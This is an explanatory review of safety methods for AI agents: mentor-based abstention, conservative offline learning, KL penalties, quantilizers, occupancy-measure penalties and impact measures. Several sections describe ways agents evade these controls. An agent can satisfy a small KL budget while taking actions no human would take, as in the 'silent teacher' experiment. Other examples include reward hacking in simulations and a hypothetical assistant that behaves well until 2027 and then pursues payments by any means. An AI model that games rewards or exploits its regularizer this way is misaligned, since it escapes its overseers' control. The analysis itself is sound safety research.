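Suppose also that a situation has a 1/r chance of being at distance r or more, for any r above 1. An agent that commits on its first step without checking the distance has an even chance of landing within a distance of 2, where committing does no harm. But its expected loss is infinite. Distances between 2 and 4 have a probability of 1/4, those between 4 and 8 have 1/8, and so on. Each band is half as likely as the one before but twice as far away, so each adds at least 0.5 to the average distance, and there are infinitely many bands.

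Liaw and Plaut proved this for every distribution with an infinite average distance. Waiting a fixed number of rounds before the first careless step doesn't help. The theorem doesn't apply if extreme situations are rare enough for the average distance to be finite.

Caution can't help either if every situation is far from the familiar. Suppose that, as in Heaven or Hell, the agent doesn't know which of two worlds it is in, but that here it can refuse to choose. It has 1,000 rounds, and every situation lies at a distance of 1,000. In the first world, the policy works everywhere and always earns 1. In the second, the reward is 1 − 0.5‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the distance. An agent that never commits forgoes 1,000 points in the first world, and an agent that commits even once loses 499 in the second. If the distance grows with the number of rounds, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret.

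Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm draws a *trusted region* around the origin with a radius of ln T, where T is the number of rounds, and always abstains outside it. It divides the region into small cells and commits in each cell until the rewards there show that committing is harmful, then abstains in that cell for good. With a million rounds, the radius is 13.8, and if L = 0.5, the worst experiment loses about 6 points, which the agent can easily tolerate.

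Regret is sublinear for any fixed distribution of situations, but it can still be large. With the 1/r distribution, about 7% of situations fall outside the trusted region. If the policy would have worked there, the agent gives up about 72,000 points over a million rounds.

Liaw and Plaut also ran simulations of up to 500,000 rounds, with rewards of either 1 everywhere or 1 − |x|. The cautious algorithm did well in all four conditions. A standard algorithm with no special caution did well in three, but failed badly when extreme situations were common and the policy also got worse with distance.

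I think the trusted region is less safe than its name suggests. Its radius depends on T but not on L, so if L were 50 instead of 0.5, an agent experimenting near the edge would lose about 690 points. The radius also grows with the agent's planned lifetime, because a longer life leaves more time to make up a loss. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is catastrophic for every T, which is a reasonable assumption for a trading account but not for a medical patient.

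### When similar situations have different consequences

All three papers assume that similar situations have similar consequences. Plaut, Zhu and Russell showed that without that assumption, even a very simple mentor isn't enough. Suppose one of 10,000 sections needs a different action from the rest, and any mistake is fatal. An agent that asks about 1,000 sections has at least a 90% chance of missing the one that differs, and about 100 of a million rounds will fall in that section.

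Whether the assumption holds depends on how the agent represents its situation. If the risk from a spot on an X-ray jumps at 3 mm, a good representation has to place 3 mm and 3.1 mm far apart. The agent needs to know the exact distances between situations, but not the whole representation. Plaut and colleagues compare knowing these distances to having a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which does not exist.

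Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, show how this can go wrong in the video game CoinRun. In training, the coin was always at the far right, so the agent learned to run right rather than to look for the coin. They then moved the coin and let the agent ask for help from a second agent trained on such levels.

Asking for help was useful even when the agent did it rarely. But when the agent asked based on its uncertainty about its next action, it mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had already passed the coin. Using an anomaly detector to decide when to ask worked better, but no method beat asking at random times.

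To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two rules directly on the test levels to decide when the agent should ask for help. One rule used the image on the screen, and under it the agent asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other used only the agent's internal features, and under it the agent asked more often when the coin was absent (13.4%) than when it was present (6.1%). Apparently the agent's features left out the coin, so a level with the coin in the wrong place looked familiar. This is one game and one training method, but the image classifier that didn't detect dogs as new failed in the same way.

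### When doing nothing is dangerous

An agent without a mentor also needs a safe way to do nothing. Liaw and Plaut build this into their model by giving abstention a reward of 0 everywhere. This assumption is usually about right for a cleaning robot, but *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) gives the example of an AI system driving on a highway, where doing nothing will probably cause a crash. *Low impact agency* (2023) extends the point to any task that needs a continuous sequence of actions and becomes harmful if interrupted. For example, an office assistant that stops halfway through the payroll leaves half the staff unpaid.

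If abstaining can also be ruinous, the theorems' guarantees no longer hold. Suppose that in an unfamiliar situation the agent would lose 7 points by committing and 50 by abstaining. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm would abstain every time, because it doesn't account for any loss from abstaining.

The usual remedy is to replace "do nothing" with a fallback that experts know to be safe, such as pulling over. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* says that designing such a fallback takes time and isn't always possible, and that the general problem is still open for tasks that need continuous control. A fallback can also be unsafe in the conditions that trigger it, such as on a flooded road with no shoulder. Asking for help works only if the mentor answers before the car reaches the bend.

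For many office tasks, though, stopping is a reasonable default. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) gave 12 language models 144 simulated tasks involving bank accounts, medical records, door locks and similar tools. The requests were harmless but vague, and the simulator made acting on a guess risky. Telling the models that they could quit raised their average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. Telling them that they must quit if they couldn't rule out harm or lacked information raised it by 0.40. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks, and its safety score rose from 1.0 to 2.2.

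Average helpfulness fell by only 0.03, which Bonagiri and colleagues describe as negligible, but that average includes several open-weight models that hardly ever quit. Among the six proprietary models, helpfulness fell by about 0.10, and GPT-4o's fell from 1.16 to 0.85. The tasks also favour quitting, since they were designed to make acting dangerous. A fairer test would include tasks where stopping halfway causes harm.

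### When the mentor doesn't know better

Low regret means only that the agent is about as safe as its mentor. If the mentor has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in each round, the chance of getting through 1,000 rounds without one is 37%. An agent that copies the mentor perfectly has zero regret but the same 37% chance. Plaut, Zhu and Russell say high-stakes systems need a mentor who is almost always safe, and if none exists, it may be better not to build them.

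Such a mentor is easiest to find when a situation is new to the agent but not to people. A manager who has handled bankruptcies can help an assistant that has never seen one. But if a new kind of fraud appears, the manager may know no more than the assistant about how to respond. If neither the agent nor the mentor has tried either of two actions, the mentor can only guess which leads to Heaven and which to Hell.

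The proofs also assume that the mentor follows a fixed policy, so the quality of the answers never changes. With ten features, the proven limit on questions allows more than 500,000 in the first million steps. But a human mentor who has already answered that many is unlikely to give the next one the same attention.

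## Do penalties on unfamiliar actions keep a trained agent safe?

Asking for help requires a mentor with time to answer. Developers can avoid relying on one by discouraging unfamiliar actions during training, so that the finished agent rarely takes them. They can lower the estimated value of actions missing from the data, subtract a penalty when the agent departs from a base policy (the KL penalty), or have the agent pick at random among a base policy's better actions. Each method helps against ordinary errors. But the KL penalty, the most common of the three, still allows a capable agent to do things that no trusted person would do.

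### Actions missing from the data

Suppose the firm trains a new assistant on three years of email logs without letting it send anything. This is *offline reinforcement learning*. The assistant learns a function Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s. Training moves each estimate towards a target:

r + γ Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward in the log, s′ is the next state, γ is the discount on later rewards, and a′ is the action the assistant's current policy would take in s′. The log contains s and a, but a′ may be an action nobody ever took. If the network overrates a′, the policy will choose it, and the error will spread to the estimates for earlier states. An offline agent can't discover the mistake by trying a′, as an online agent would.

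Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added a penalty to counter this. Their method picks the Q that minimises

α × (average Q of the actions the policy favours − average Q of the actions in the log) + ½ × (average squared distance from the target).

The penalty lowers the estimated values of actions the policy favours and raises those of actions people took. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, explains that the penalty mostly affects unfamiliar actions because the squared-error term limits how far it can move the value of a logged action, but nothing stops it from lowering the value of an action with no data.

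Kumar and colleagues proved that if α is large enough, the estimated value of a policy is very probably no higher than its true value. Apart from sampling error, the underestimate grows with α times this quantity, which accumulates over the states the policy goes on to visit:

E_π[π(a|s) / π_β(a|s) − 1]

Here π_β is the policy that produced the log. Suppose people sent a reminder 90% of the time and waited 10% of the time. A policy that always waits scores 1/0.1 − 1 = 9. A policy that always takes an action people took once in a thousand times scores 999. This quantity is the *χ² (chi-squared) divergence*, which also appears in a newer method described below.

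Conservative Q-learning often earned two to five times the final reward of earlier offline methods. But *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that Conservative Q-learning performed worse on two simulated movement tasks as the share of random behaviour in the data rose.

The method corrects wrong estimates of value, but it treats the rewards in the log as correct. If a former employee bullied clients and the clients paid, the assistant will learn that bullying works, and the method won't penalize bullying because it is familiar.

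### What ten nats can buy

A penalty for leaving a base policy can help even when the reward is wrong, because it applies however good an action looks. The usual measure is the KL divergence of the agent's policy π from the base policy β:

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a) / β(a))

The sum runs over the possible actions, and the unit is the *nat*, from "natural logarithm". Training then maximises

expected reward − λ × KL(π‖β),

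where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A developer can instead set a KL budget, a total that the agent may not exceed.

This measure has an advantage for safety because any policy that might take an action to which the base policy gives zero probability has an infinite divergence. Cohen and colleagues contrast this with total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved, regardless of where it went. With a limit on total variation, an agent could follow a perfectly trustworthy base policy most of the time and put the rest of its probability on the highest-reward action, even one the base policy would never take.

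The weakness of a KL penalty is that it stays surprisingly small for actions the base policy is very unlikely to take. Suppose an event has probability p under the base policy. An agent can make the event certain with a KL divergence of ln(1/p), the smallest possible, by copying what the base policy does in the cases where the event happens. For an event with a probability of 1 in 22,026, that is 10 nats. With 20 nats, an agent can guarantee an event that the base policy would produce once in 485 million attempts.

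A much smaller budget of 1 nat is enough for an agent to raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to about 9.5%. This is possible because the penalty is an average over what the agent does, and the agent can behave exactly like the base policy the rest of the time.

### Sampling from the top one per cent

A *quantilizer* limits how much more likely each action can become. Jessica Taylor proposed it in a 2016 workshop paper while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it, the agent ranks actions by expected reward and picks at random from the top n% of a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the resulting limit as

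Q_q(a) ≤ D(a) / q,

where D(a) is the base probability of action a, q is the fraction kept, and Q_q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer picks it. With q = 0.01, no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as before. A harm that the base policy causes once in a million choices happens at most once in 10,000.

A quantilizer that keeps the top 1% has a KL divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, from its base policy. An agent with the same KL budget could take an action about 38% of the time even if the base policy takes it only once in a million times. The quantilizer therefore protects much better against rare harms for the same average departure from the base policy.

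Taylor's guarantee concerns the part of performance that the reward leaves out. If that part can only be a loss, and the loss averages k under the base policy, then

expected performance ≥ expected reward − k/q.

If ordinary staff cause hidden losses of 0.02 points per action, an assistant that samples from the top 10% of their actions loses at most 0.2 points on average, and one that samples from the top 1% loses at most 2. Taylor also proved that, under these conditions, no other strategy guarantees a better result for the same limit on departures from the base policy.

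The guarantee fails if the reward can also leave out benefits of any size. Suppose a manager's friendly phone calls earn goodwill that the reward ignores, and occasional threats destroy about as much goodwill as the calls earn, so the average hidden loss is about zero. If threats bring in payments faster, a quantilizer will keep the threats and drop the calls. Carey proved that only plain imitation has any guarantee when the hidden benefits have no size limit.

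Carey tested quantilizers on three games with flawed rewards. In all three, they did better on the true objective than agents that simply maximised the reward. Sampling from the top 1% did much better than plain imitation in a game where a one-legged robot hops forward, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in a driving game and in video pinball. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball, so the theory was a poor guide to the results. The quantilizers had only a limited set of human games to learn from, and they copied the best ones imperfectly.

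Repeated choices weaken the hundredfold limit. Suppose a campaign against a late-paying client takes three messages, and at each step the base policy would send the next one with a probability of 1%. The base policy would then run the whole campaign with a probability of one in a million. But if each message ranks highest at its step, a quantilizer that keeps the top 1% at every step is certain to send all three. Ranking whole plans would restore the limit, but there are far more plans than actions. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives an algorithm for many-step problems with a finite number of states. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the problem, so quantilizing over many steps isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary planning in these problems.

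A quantilizer also depends on its base distribution. If the firm uses a model trained to imitate its manager, and that model gives a 1 in 1,000 chance to an action the manager would never take, the quantilizer may take it 10% of the time.

### Why an imitator leaves room for things nobody would do

Cohen and colleagues study that gap between a trusted person and a model of that person. A language model's base policy is usually a network that predicts text, and developers can't regularise to the people who wrote the text.

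KL divergence depends on the order of the two policies. Suppose the manager never tells a client's customers about a debt, but the imitator does so with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The divergence of the manager from the imitator is only 0.001 nats, so the imitation is excellent by the standard that training uses. The divergence of the imitator from the manager is infinite, because the imitator might do something the manager never would. An agent can therefore stay very close to a very good imitator and still have an infinite divergence from the manager.

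When a careful imitator faces a situation it has never seen the manager in, it doesn't know enough to rule out everything the manager wouldn't do, so it has to give some of those actions a chance of happening. A reward-seeking agent can then choose one of them and take it with certainty.

Cohen and colleagues proved how cheap this can be for an ideal Bayesian imitator ξ, which considers every computable model of the people it imitates and gives shorter programs more weight. Their theorem, "Little constraint in novel situations", concerns any event E that has never happened before and happens now. For any target value v below the best achievable, there is a policy π that does better than v with

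KL(π‖ξ) < [d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v ξ(x))] / log 2.

The K of something is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, U is the objective, x is the history so far, and d is a small constant. The last K term is the hardest to interpret. It is the length of the shortest program that computes the product of the target and the probability that the imitator gave to the history, and choosing a convenient target can make that program shorter.

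The proof adapts the trap models from Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem. Every model of the manager has a twin that behaves identically until E happens and then pursues the reward by any means. Like a trap, the twin keeps a fixed share of the imitator's belief until E. But while traps keep the agent away from E, the twins leave it free to optimise ruthlessly after E, because the imitator considers it possible that the manager would do the same.

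For example, E could be the arrival of January 2027. No email in the log dates from 2027, so the log fits a manager who is polite only until then. This is Goodman's "grue" problem again. An assistant could behave well until New Year and then switch to a plan that gets every invoice paid. The KL penalty for doing so would depend only on the length of the description the switch requires.

If the description takes 50 bits, the theorem's formula gives a limit of about 72 nats. The argument supports a lower limit of about 35 nats, because each bit halves the twin's weight and so adds ln 2 nats. Either limit is a total for the rest of the agent's life, however many actions it takes.

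More training data barely helps. The simplest events eventually all happen, so those that haven't happened yet take longer to describe, but Cohen and colleagues proved that the length of this description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. One such function is the logarithm of the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of steps, which in base 2 is only about 3 after 10¹⁰⁰ steps. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering road conditions that are missing from even enormous company datasets.

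The theorem shows that a modest budget allows a policy with nearly the highest possible reward. That policy is dangerous only if the reward has errors that matter near its maximum. The theorem also describes an imitator that nobody can build, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same weakness in a real language model.

### A teacher that stopped talking

The experiment used the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model, which only predicts text. Mixtral wrote the student's lines in a conversation, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning, with Mixtral as its base policy, wrote the teacher's. A separate model rated how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that rating was the agent's reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

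A conventional KL penalty proved hard to tune. Either the agent found a strategy whose reward far outweighed the penalty, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never learned anything. Cohen and colleagues therefore built a policy that could not exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of the four because it had learned much less than the others.

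When allowed to diverge from the base model by 20 nats, the agent playing the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and silence leaves room for many replies. Much of the divergence came at the start, because after a few empty lines the base model also gives a high probability to more of them, so continuing adds almost no divergence. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more rewards. A limit of 10 nats was too small for it to change the spacing or guarantee silence, but it used nearly all of the limit to move in that direction and partly succeeded.

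GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of conversations.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat teacher against base model | 11.3% to 88.7% | 4.0% to 96.0% |
| 10-nat teacher against base model | 15.3% to 84.7% | 29.0% to 71.0% |
| 20-nat teacher against 10-nat teacher | 17.7% to 82.3% | 14.3% to 85.7% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo is a weak judge by today's standards, but the teacher's silence is obvious in the transcripts. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations includes a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the 10-nat agent was more than 10 nats from the people whose text trained Mixtral, even though it stayed within 10 nats of Mixtral itself.

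In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty replies were about as frequent as in shorter ones for the 10-nat agents and more frequent for the 20-nat agents, although the average divergence per token was lower. A total divergence of 20 nats averages 0.08 nats per token over 256 tokens but only 0.002 over 10,000, so developers who watch only the average could miss a permanent change of behaviour.

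The experiment supports part of the theory by showing that an agent can steer a real imitator into simple behaviour that people wouldn't display, while incurring only a small penalty. It doesn't show that maximising reward is itself simple enough to keep the penalty small, because the behaviour was silence, which is simple for other reasons. The harm was also trivial, and it came from one model and one crude reward.

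### When the base policy is too sure of itself

Neural networks can also fail in the opposite direction. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu et al., 2022) studied base policies for simulated robots. Each policy outputs a mean action and a variance meant to reflect its uncertainty. The variance should grow away from the demonstrations, but it collapsed almost to zero in networks trained in the standard way.

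One term in the KL penalty is the squared difference between the two policies' mean actions, divided by twice the base policy's variance. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviation is also 1, this term is 0.5. If the standard deviation shrinks to 0.01, the term becomes 5,000. The penalty then pulls the agent towards a largely arbitrary action in states the base policy's training data didn't cover, and training becomes slow and unstable. Rudner and colleagues replaced the base policy's neural network with a Gaussian process, whose variance grows with distance from the data, and the robots learned much better.

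The proposed remedy loosens the penalty in unfamiliar states so that the agent can find something better than a bad guess. But the silent teacher exploited that same loosening. A well-calibrated base policy gives a reward-seeking agent more freedom in states where nobody knows what is safe, while an overconfident one enforces an arbitrary choice there. I don't think adjusting the base policy's uncertainty can solve both problems. The agent needs another option when the base policy is uncertain, such as asking for help.

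### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose that option, with a pessimistic imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) as the base policy. This imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator gives it. Suppose the assistant has three such models of its manager.

| Action | Model A | Model B | Model C | Lowest |
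|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a reminder | 90% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Wait | 10% | 19.9% | 30% | 10% |
| Tell the client's customers | 0% | 0.1% | 20% | 0% |

The lowest probabilities add up to only 60%, so the imitator asks the manager what to do the other 40% of the time. Where the models agree, the total approaches 100% and the imitator stops asking.

If the true model of the manager is among the plausible ones, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the manager would. An agent's KL divergence from this imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the manager, so a budget measured against the imitator is at least as strict as one measured against the manager, and no finite budget allows an action the manager would never take. An ordinary imitator follows the principle "don't do anything you know I would never do", while the pessimistic one also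 rules out anything the manager might never do.

A parameter α sets which models count as plausible. If the true model starts with a weight of 1% and the designers accept a 1% chance of ever excluding it, α has to be below 1 in 10,000. The imitator asks questions less often over time, since the cubes of its probabilities of asking add up to a finite number. If it asked with probability 1/t^0.4 at step t, it would meet that condition and still ask about 6,600 questions in the first million steps.

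Nobody could build this imitator for a language model, because it would have to track an enormous set of models and find the lowest probability among them. Ordinary training produces only one network that fits the data well, not the others that would fit almost as well. Cohen and colleagues suggest an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks, as a possible step. But they hesitate to recommend it where a catastrophe could happen, because all the networks might miss the same possibility.

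Progress since then has been limited. When the paper appeared at a conference in July 2025, Cohen and colleagues still called their proposal a theoretical alternative. The Golden Handcuffs agent that Ebtekar and Cohen proposed in 2026 is also an idealisation, and it doesn't try to stay near a human policy. Offline reinforcement learning does use ensembles in practice. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) trains several models of how the world responds, and their combined confidence is lower away from the data. Training time grows in proportion to the number of models, so the method would take a lot of compute for a large language model. The ensemble also models the world rather than what a trusted person would do.

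### Penalising unfamiliar states

An agent can take familiar actions and still reach a very unfamiliar state. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a simulated system that doses insulin for diabetes patients and whose reward puts too much weight on the cost of the drug. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each dose stays close to it in its actions, but over many doses the patient's blood sugar rises far above the healthy range.

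They therefore penalise differences in the *occupancy measure*, which records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits counting for less. They also replace KL with the χ² divergence. If an agent always ends up in one state and action, and the base policy reaches that pair 1 time in 22,026, the KL divergence is 10 but the χ² divergence is 22,025.

Their theory starts from a definition of a reasonable reward. In the situations that the base policy meets, the reward has some correlation r with what the designers really want. They proved that

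true gain ≥ (1/r) × [reward gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)],

where the gains are improvements over the base policy in standard deviations, and χ² is the divergence between the occupancy measures. Suppose r is 0.8. If χ² is 1, a reward gain of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5. For the agent that always ends up in the 1-in-22,026 case, the reward would have to improve by 89 standard deviations before the theorem guaranteed anything. They also proved that almost no penalty on actions alone can give a guarantee of this kind.

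Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five simulations, with these median scores on the true objective (higher is better).

| Simulation | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions | Trained on the true objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
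| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot replies | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |

Without a penalty, every agent did worse than its base policy. In the traffic simulation, where the reward was average speed, self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps so that highway traffic could move freely. Either penalty prevented most of the damage. For insulin, the KL penalty on actions brought no improvement over the base policy, while the χ² penalty on states and actions achieved about 86% of the improvement that training on the true objective did. For the pandemic, even the best variant, a KL penalty on states, achieved only about a fifth of the possible improvement.

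These scores use each method's best penalty strength, judged by the true objective, which real designers can't measure. The χ² and occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of strengths, so a designer would be less likely to choose a bad one. In the traffic simulation, however, a χ² penalty on states alone scored −2.18, worse than the ordinary KL penalty on actions.

For a chatbot that gives a single reply, penalising the occupancy measure is equivalent to penalising actions, because its actions affect no later state. Only the change from KL to χ² makes a difference in that setting, and the difference was small. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) also proposes χ² for training on human preferences, to stop models getting worse as they optimise a learned reward. Laidlaw and colleagues expect states to matter more as language models hold longer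 conversations and use tools.

The χ² penalty should penalize the silent teacher's strategy much more heavily, but I doubt it fully answers Cohen and colleagues. It still measures distance from a base policy, which may be an imitator that assigns some probability to the wrong actions. The penalty also has to be estimated, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the agent's states from the base policy's and use its output as the penalty. That network is a novelty detector, and it could miss a difference for the same reasons as the image detectors described earlier.

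### Do reasoning models still use the penalty?

Some developers have dropped this penalty. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, describes how to train a language model to reason at length about maths problems. It starts from GRPO, a widely used training method whose objective subtracts β × KL(π‖π_ref), where π_ref is a frozen copy of the initial model. *DAPO* removes that term on the grounds that a reasoning model's behaviour can move a long way from the initial model during training, so "this restriction is not necessary".

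In training from human feedback, the reward comes from a learned model that an agent can exploit. *DAPO* also replaces this reward, giving +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one on maths problems with whole-number answers. The resulting model scored 50% on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, compared with 47% for an earlier DeepSeek model built on the same base, and needed half as many training steps. *DAPO* doesn't test how much of the gain came from removing the KL term.

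*DAPO* keeps another limit, called *clipping*, which restricts how far training can move each token's probability in one round. But clipping compares the model with its previous version, not with the original model. *DAPO* also raises the limit on increases from 20% to 28% per round so that unlikely tokens can become more common. If a token's probability rose by the full 28% every round, it could go from 1 in 22,026 to nearly certain in about 41 rounds.

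Dropping the penalty makes sense when a rule can check the answer, because the reward is then closer to what the developers want. The argument is weaker for an office assistant, since no rule can check everything that matters about a letter to a client. The reason given in *DAPO* is about how well the model learns to reason, not whether the penalty was also preventing harm.

*UloRL* (2025), on training models to produce very long outputs, followed DAPO in removing the KL penalty. Research on KL penalties continues, partly for the different purpose of keeping abilities that a model had before training. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a variant for this purpose. In a small simulated task with several correct answers, the variant preserved a wider range of those answers than ordinary KL penalties while keeping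 accuracy high.

In their 2025 abstract, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all cutting-edge language models use a KL penalty towards a predictive base model. *DAPO* and *UloRL* show that some reasoning models were already being trained without this penalty that year. The strongest commercial models are harder to assess because their developers publish few details of training. *DAPO* criticizes the lack of such details for OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1.

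## Do impact measures penalise novelty or something else?

Most impact measures penalise something other than novelty. They compare an agent's effects with a baseline rather than a record of past behaviour, so an action can draw the same penalty however many times the agent has taken it. The main exception is an early proposal called whitelisting.

Nearly all impact measures use the formula given earlier, reward minus a multiple of the deviation from a baseline. Krakovna and colleagues write the multiplier as β, and later papers, such as *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write it as λ. A KL penalty has the same form, but it measures distance from another policy's actions rather than a change in the world.

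### A list of permitted changes

In *Worrying about the Vase* (2018), Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, proposed listing the effects an agent may have instead of the ones it must avoid. Designers would show the agent examples of acceptable changes and penalise it for every other kind. Turner later developed attainable utility preservation, described below.

The agent divides what it sees into objects and gives each object a probability of being a vase, a chair and so on. Suppose a robot is 95% sure that an object is a vase and 5% sure that it is a heap of shards. The robot bumps into the object, and the two probabilities swap. A probability of 0.9 has moved from "vase" to "shards". That change isn't on the list, so the robot receives a penalty proportional to the 0.9. Each entry on the list covers a change in one direction only, so the robot can be allowed to mend a vase and still be penalised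 for breaking one.

Named categories are crude, so TurnTrout also suggested treating each object as a point in a learned space where similar objects lie close together. If an object moves from z₁ to z₂, its dissimilarity to the list is the smallest value of

distance(z₁, z_start) + distance(z₂, z_end)

over all the listed changes, each of which runs from some z_start to some z_end. Suppose the only listed change is washing a plate, which runs from (0, 0) to (1, 0). Washing a slightly different plate, from (0.1, 0) to (1, 0.2), scores 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. Breaking a vase, from (5, 0) to (5, 3), scores 5 + 5 = 10.

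This is a novelty test that uses the list as its reference history. People choose the examples on the list, so a bad habit that fills an agent's log gets onto the list only if somebody shows it to the agent as acceptable.

TurnTrout tested whitelisting in 100 random grids, each at most five squares by five. An ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases. At reasonable levels of sensor noise, the whitelisting agent completed every grid without breaking any.

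Whitelisting has the weaknesses of other novelty tests. Its results depend on the categories it uses. TurnTrout points out that it would not penalise an agent for passing a strong magnet over a hard drive, since the wiped drive would still be classed as a drive. This gap is serious for an office assistant, because almost everything it can damage is information. A sufficiently gradual change would also escape the penalty, much like the reminder letter that gets slightly firmer every week, because the tested version discounts small shifts in belief that might be sensor noise.

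A whitelisting agent may also try to stop people from making unlisted changes, which TurnTrout calls "clinginess". One possible remedy is to combine the list with a baseline, so that for each kind of change, the agent is penalised only for the number above what would have happened without it.

### A robot, a vase and two penalties

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation measure how much an action alters what the agent could do afterwards, and neither requires a list of permitted changes.

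Suppose a robot starts at the top left of a grid with two rows of three squares and has to reach the top right. A vase stands on the top middle square. The robot can get there in two steps by walking through the vase and breaking it, or in four by going around along the bottom row.

Relative reachability, from Krakovna and colleagues, is the average loss of access to every possible state s:

d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(b; s) − R(s_t; s), 0)

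Here s_t is the current state, b is the baseline state, |S| is the number of states, and R(x; y) measures how easily the agent can get from x to y. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can ever get there and 0 if it can't. In a discounted version, R is smaller when getting there takes longer.

The example has 11 states. While the vase is intact, the robot can be on any of five squares, and once the vase is broken, it can be on any of six. The robot can reach all 11 states from the start, but after it breaks the vase, it can no longer reach the five in which the vase is intact, so the deviation is 5/11, or about 0.45. The detour keeps all 11 states reachable, so its deviation is zero. If the robot loses 0.1 points per step, it loses an extra 0.2 on the detour, and it will take the detour if β is above 0.44.

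Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions that it doesn't pursue. For each one, the agent learns Q_i(s, a), the most it could earn from that reward if it took action a in state s and then did its best. The penalty is

λ × Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅),

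where ∅ means doing nothing. Dividing by the second sum stops the penalty from depending on the scale of the auxiliary rewards.

Suppose the robot has two auxiliary goals. One gives a point for every step on which the vase is intact, and the other gives a point for every step the robot spends on the bottom-right square. With a discount of 0.9, a point on every step forever is worth 10. If the robot does nothing on its first step, it can earn 10 from the vase goal and 7.29 from the corner goal, since it would reach the corner on its fourth step. If it walks into the vase, it can earn 0 from the vase goal and 8.1 from the corner goal, because it is closer to the corner. Before it is multiplied by λ, the penalty is (10 + 0.81)/17.29, or about 0.63. For the first step of the detour, it is 0.81/17.29, or about 0.05.

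The table adds up the deviations along each route, assuming that the run continues after the robot arrives.

| Route | Whitelisting | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the vase (2 steps) | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Around the vase (4 steps) | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

AUP penalises the robot slightly for every step because moving changes how soon it could reach the corner. The robot takes the detour if λ is above about 0.37.

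Neither calculation depends on whether the robot has broken a vase before. If someone put out an identical vase every morning and the robot broke it every day for a year, relative reachability would still give 0.45 on the last day.

The vase goal makes the arithmetic easy, but designers don't have to think of it. Turner and colleagues used random auxiliary rewards, giving each state an arbitrary value between 0 and 1. In a grid where the agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, five random rewards were enough to make it do so. Their explanation is that an agent able to achieve one goal tends to be able to achieve others, so an action that ruins its ability to achieve many arbitrary goals probably also ruins its ability to achieve the one the designers care about.

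AUP also penalises gains in ability, whereas the usual form of relative reachability counts only losses. Suppose the office assistant finds the administrator's password. It can now do more of almost everything, so AUP penalises the change heavily and relative reachability doesn't penalise it. Krakovna and colleagues warn that penalising gains can also hinder desirable changes.

Novelty does affect these measures in one way, because agents have to learn which states they can reach. In Krakovna and colleagues' implementation, one state counts as reachable from another only once the agent has observed transitions that connect them. If the agent has never found a way to reach a state, losing access to that state adds nothing to the penalty. An agent with a learned impact measure may therefore underestimate its impact in the places it knows least about.

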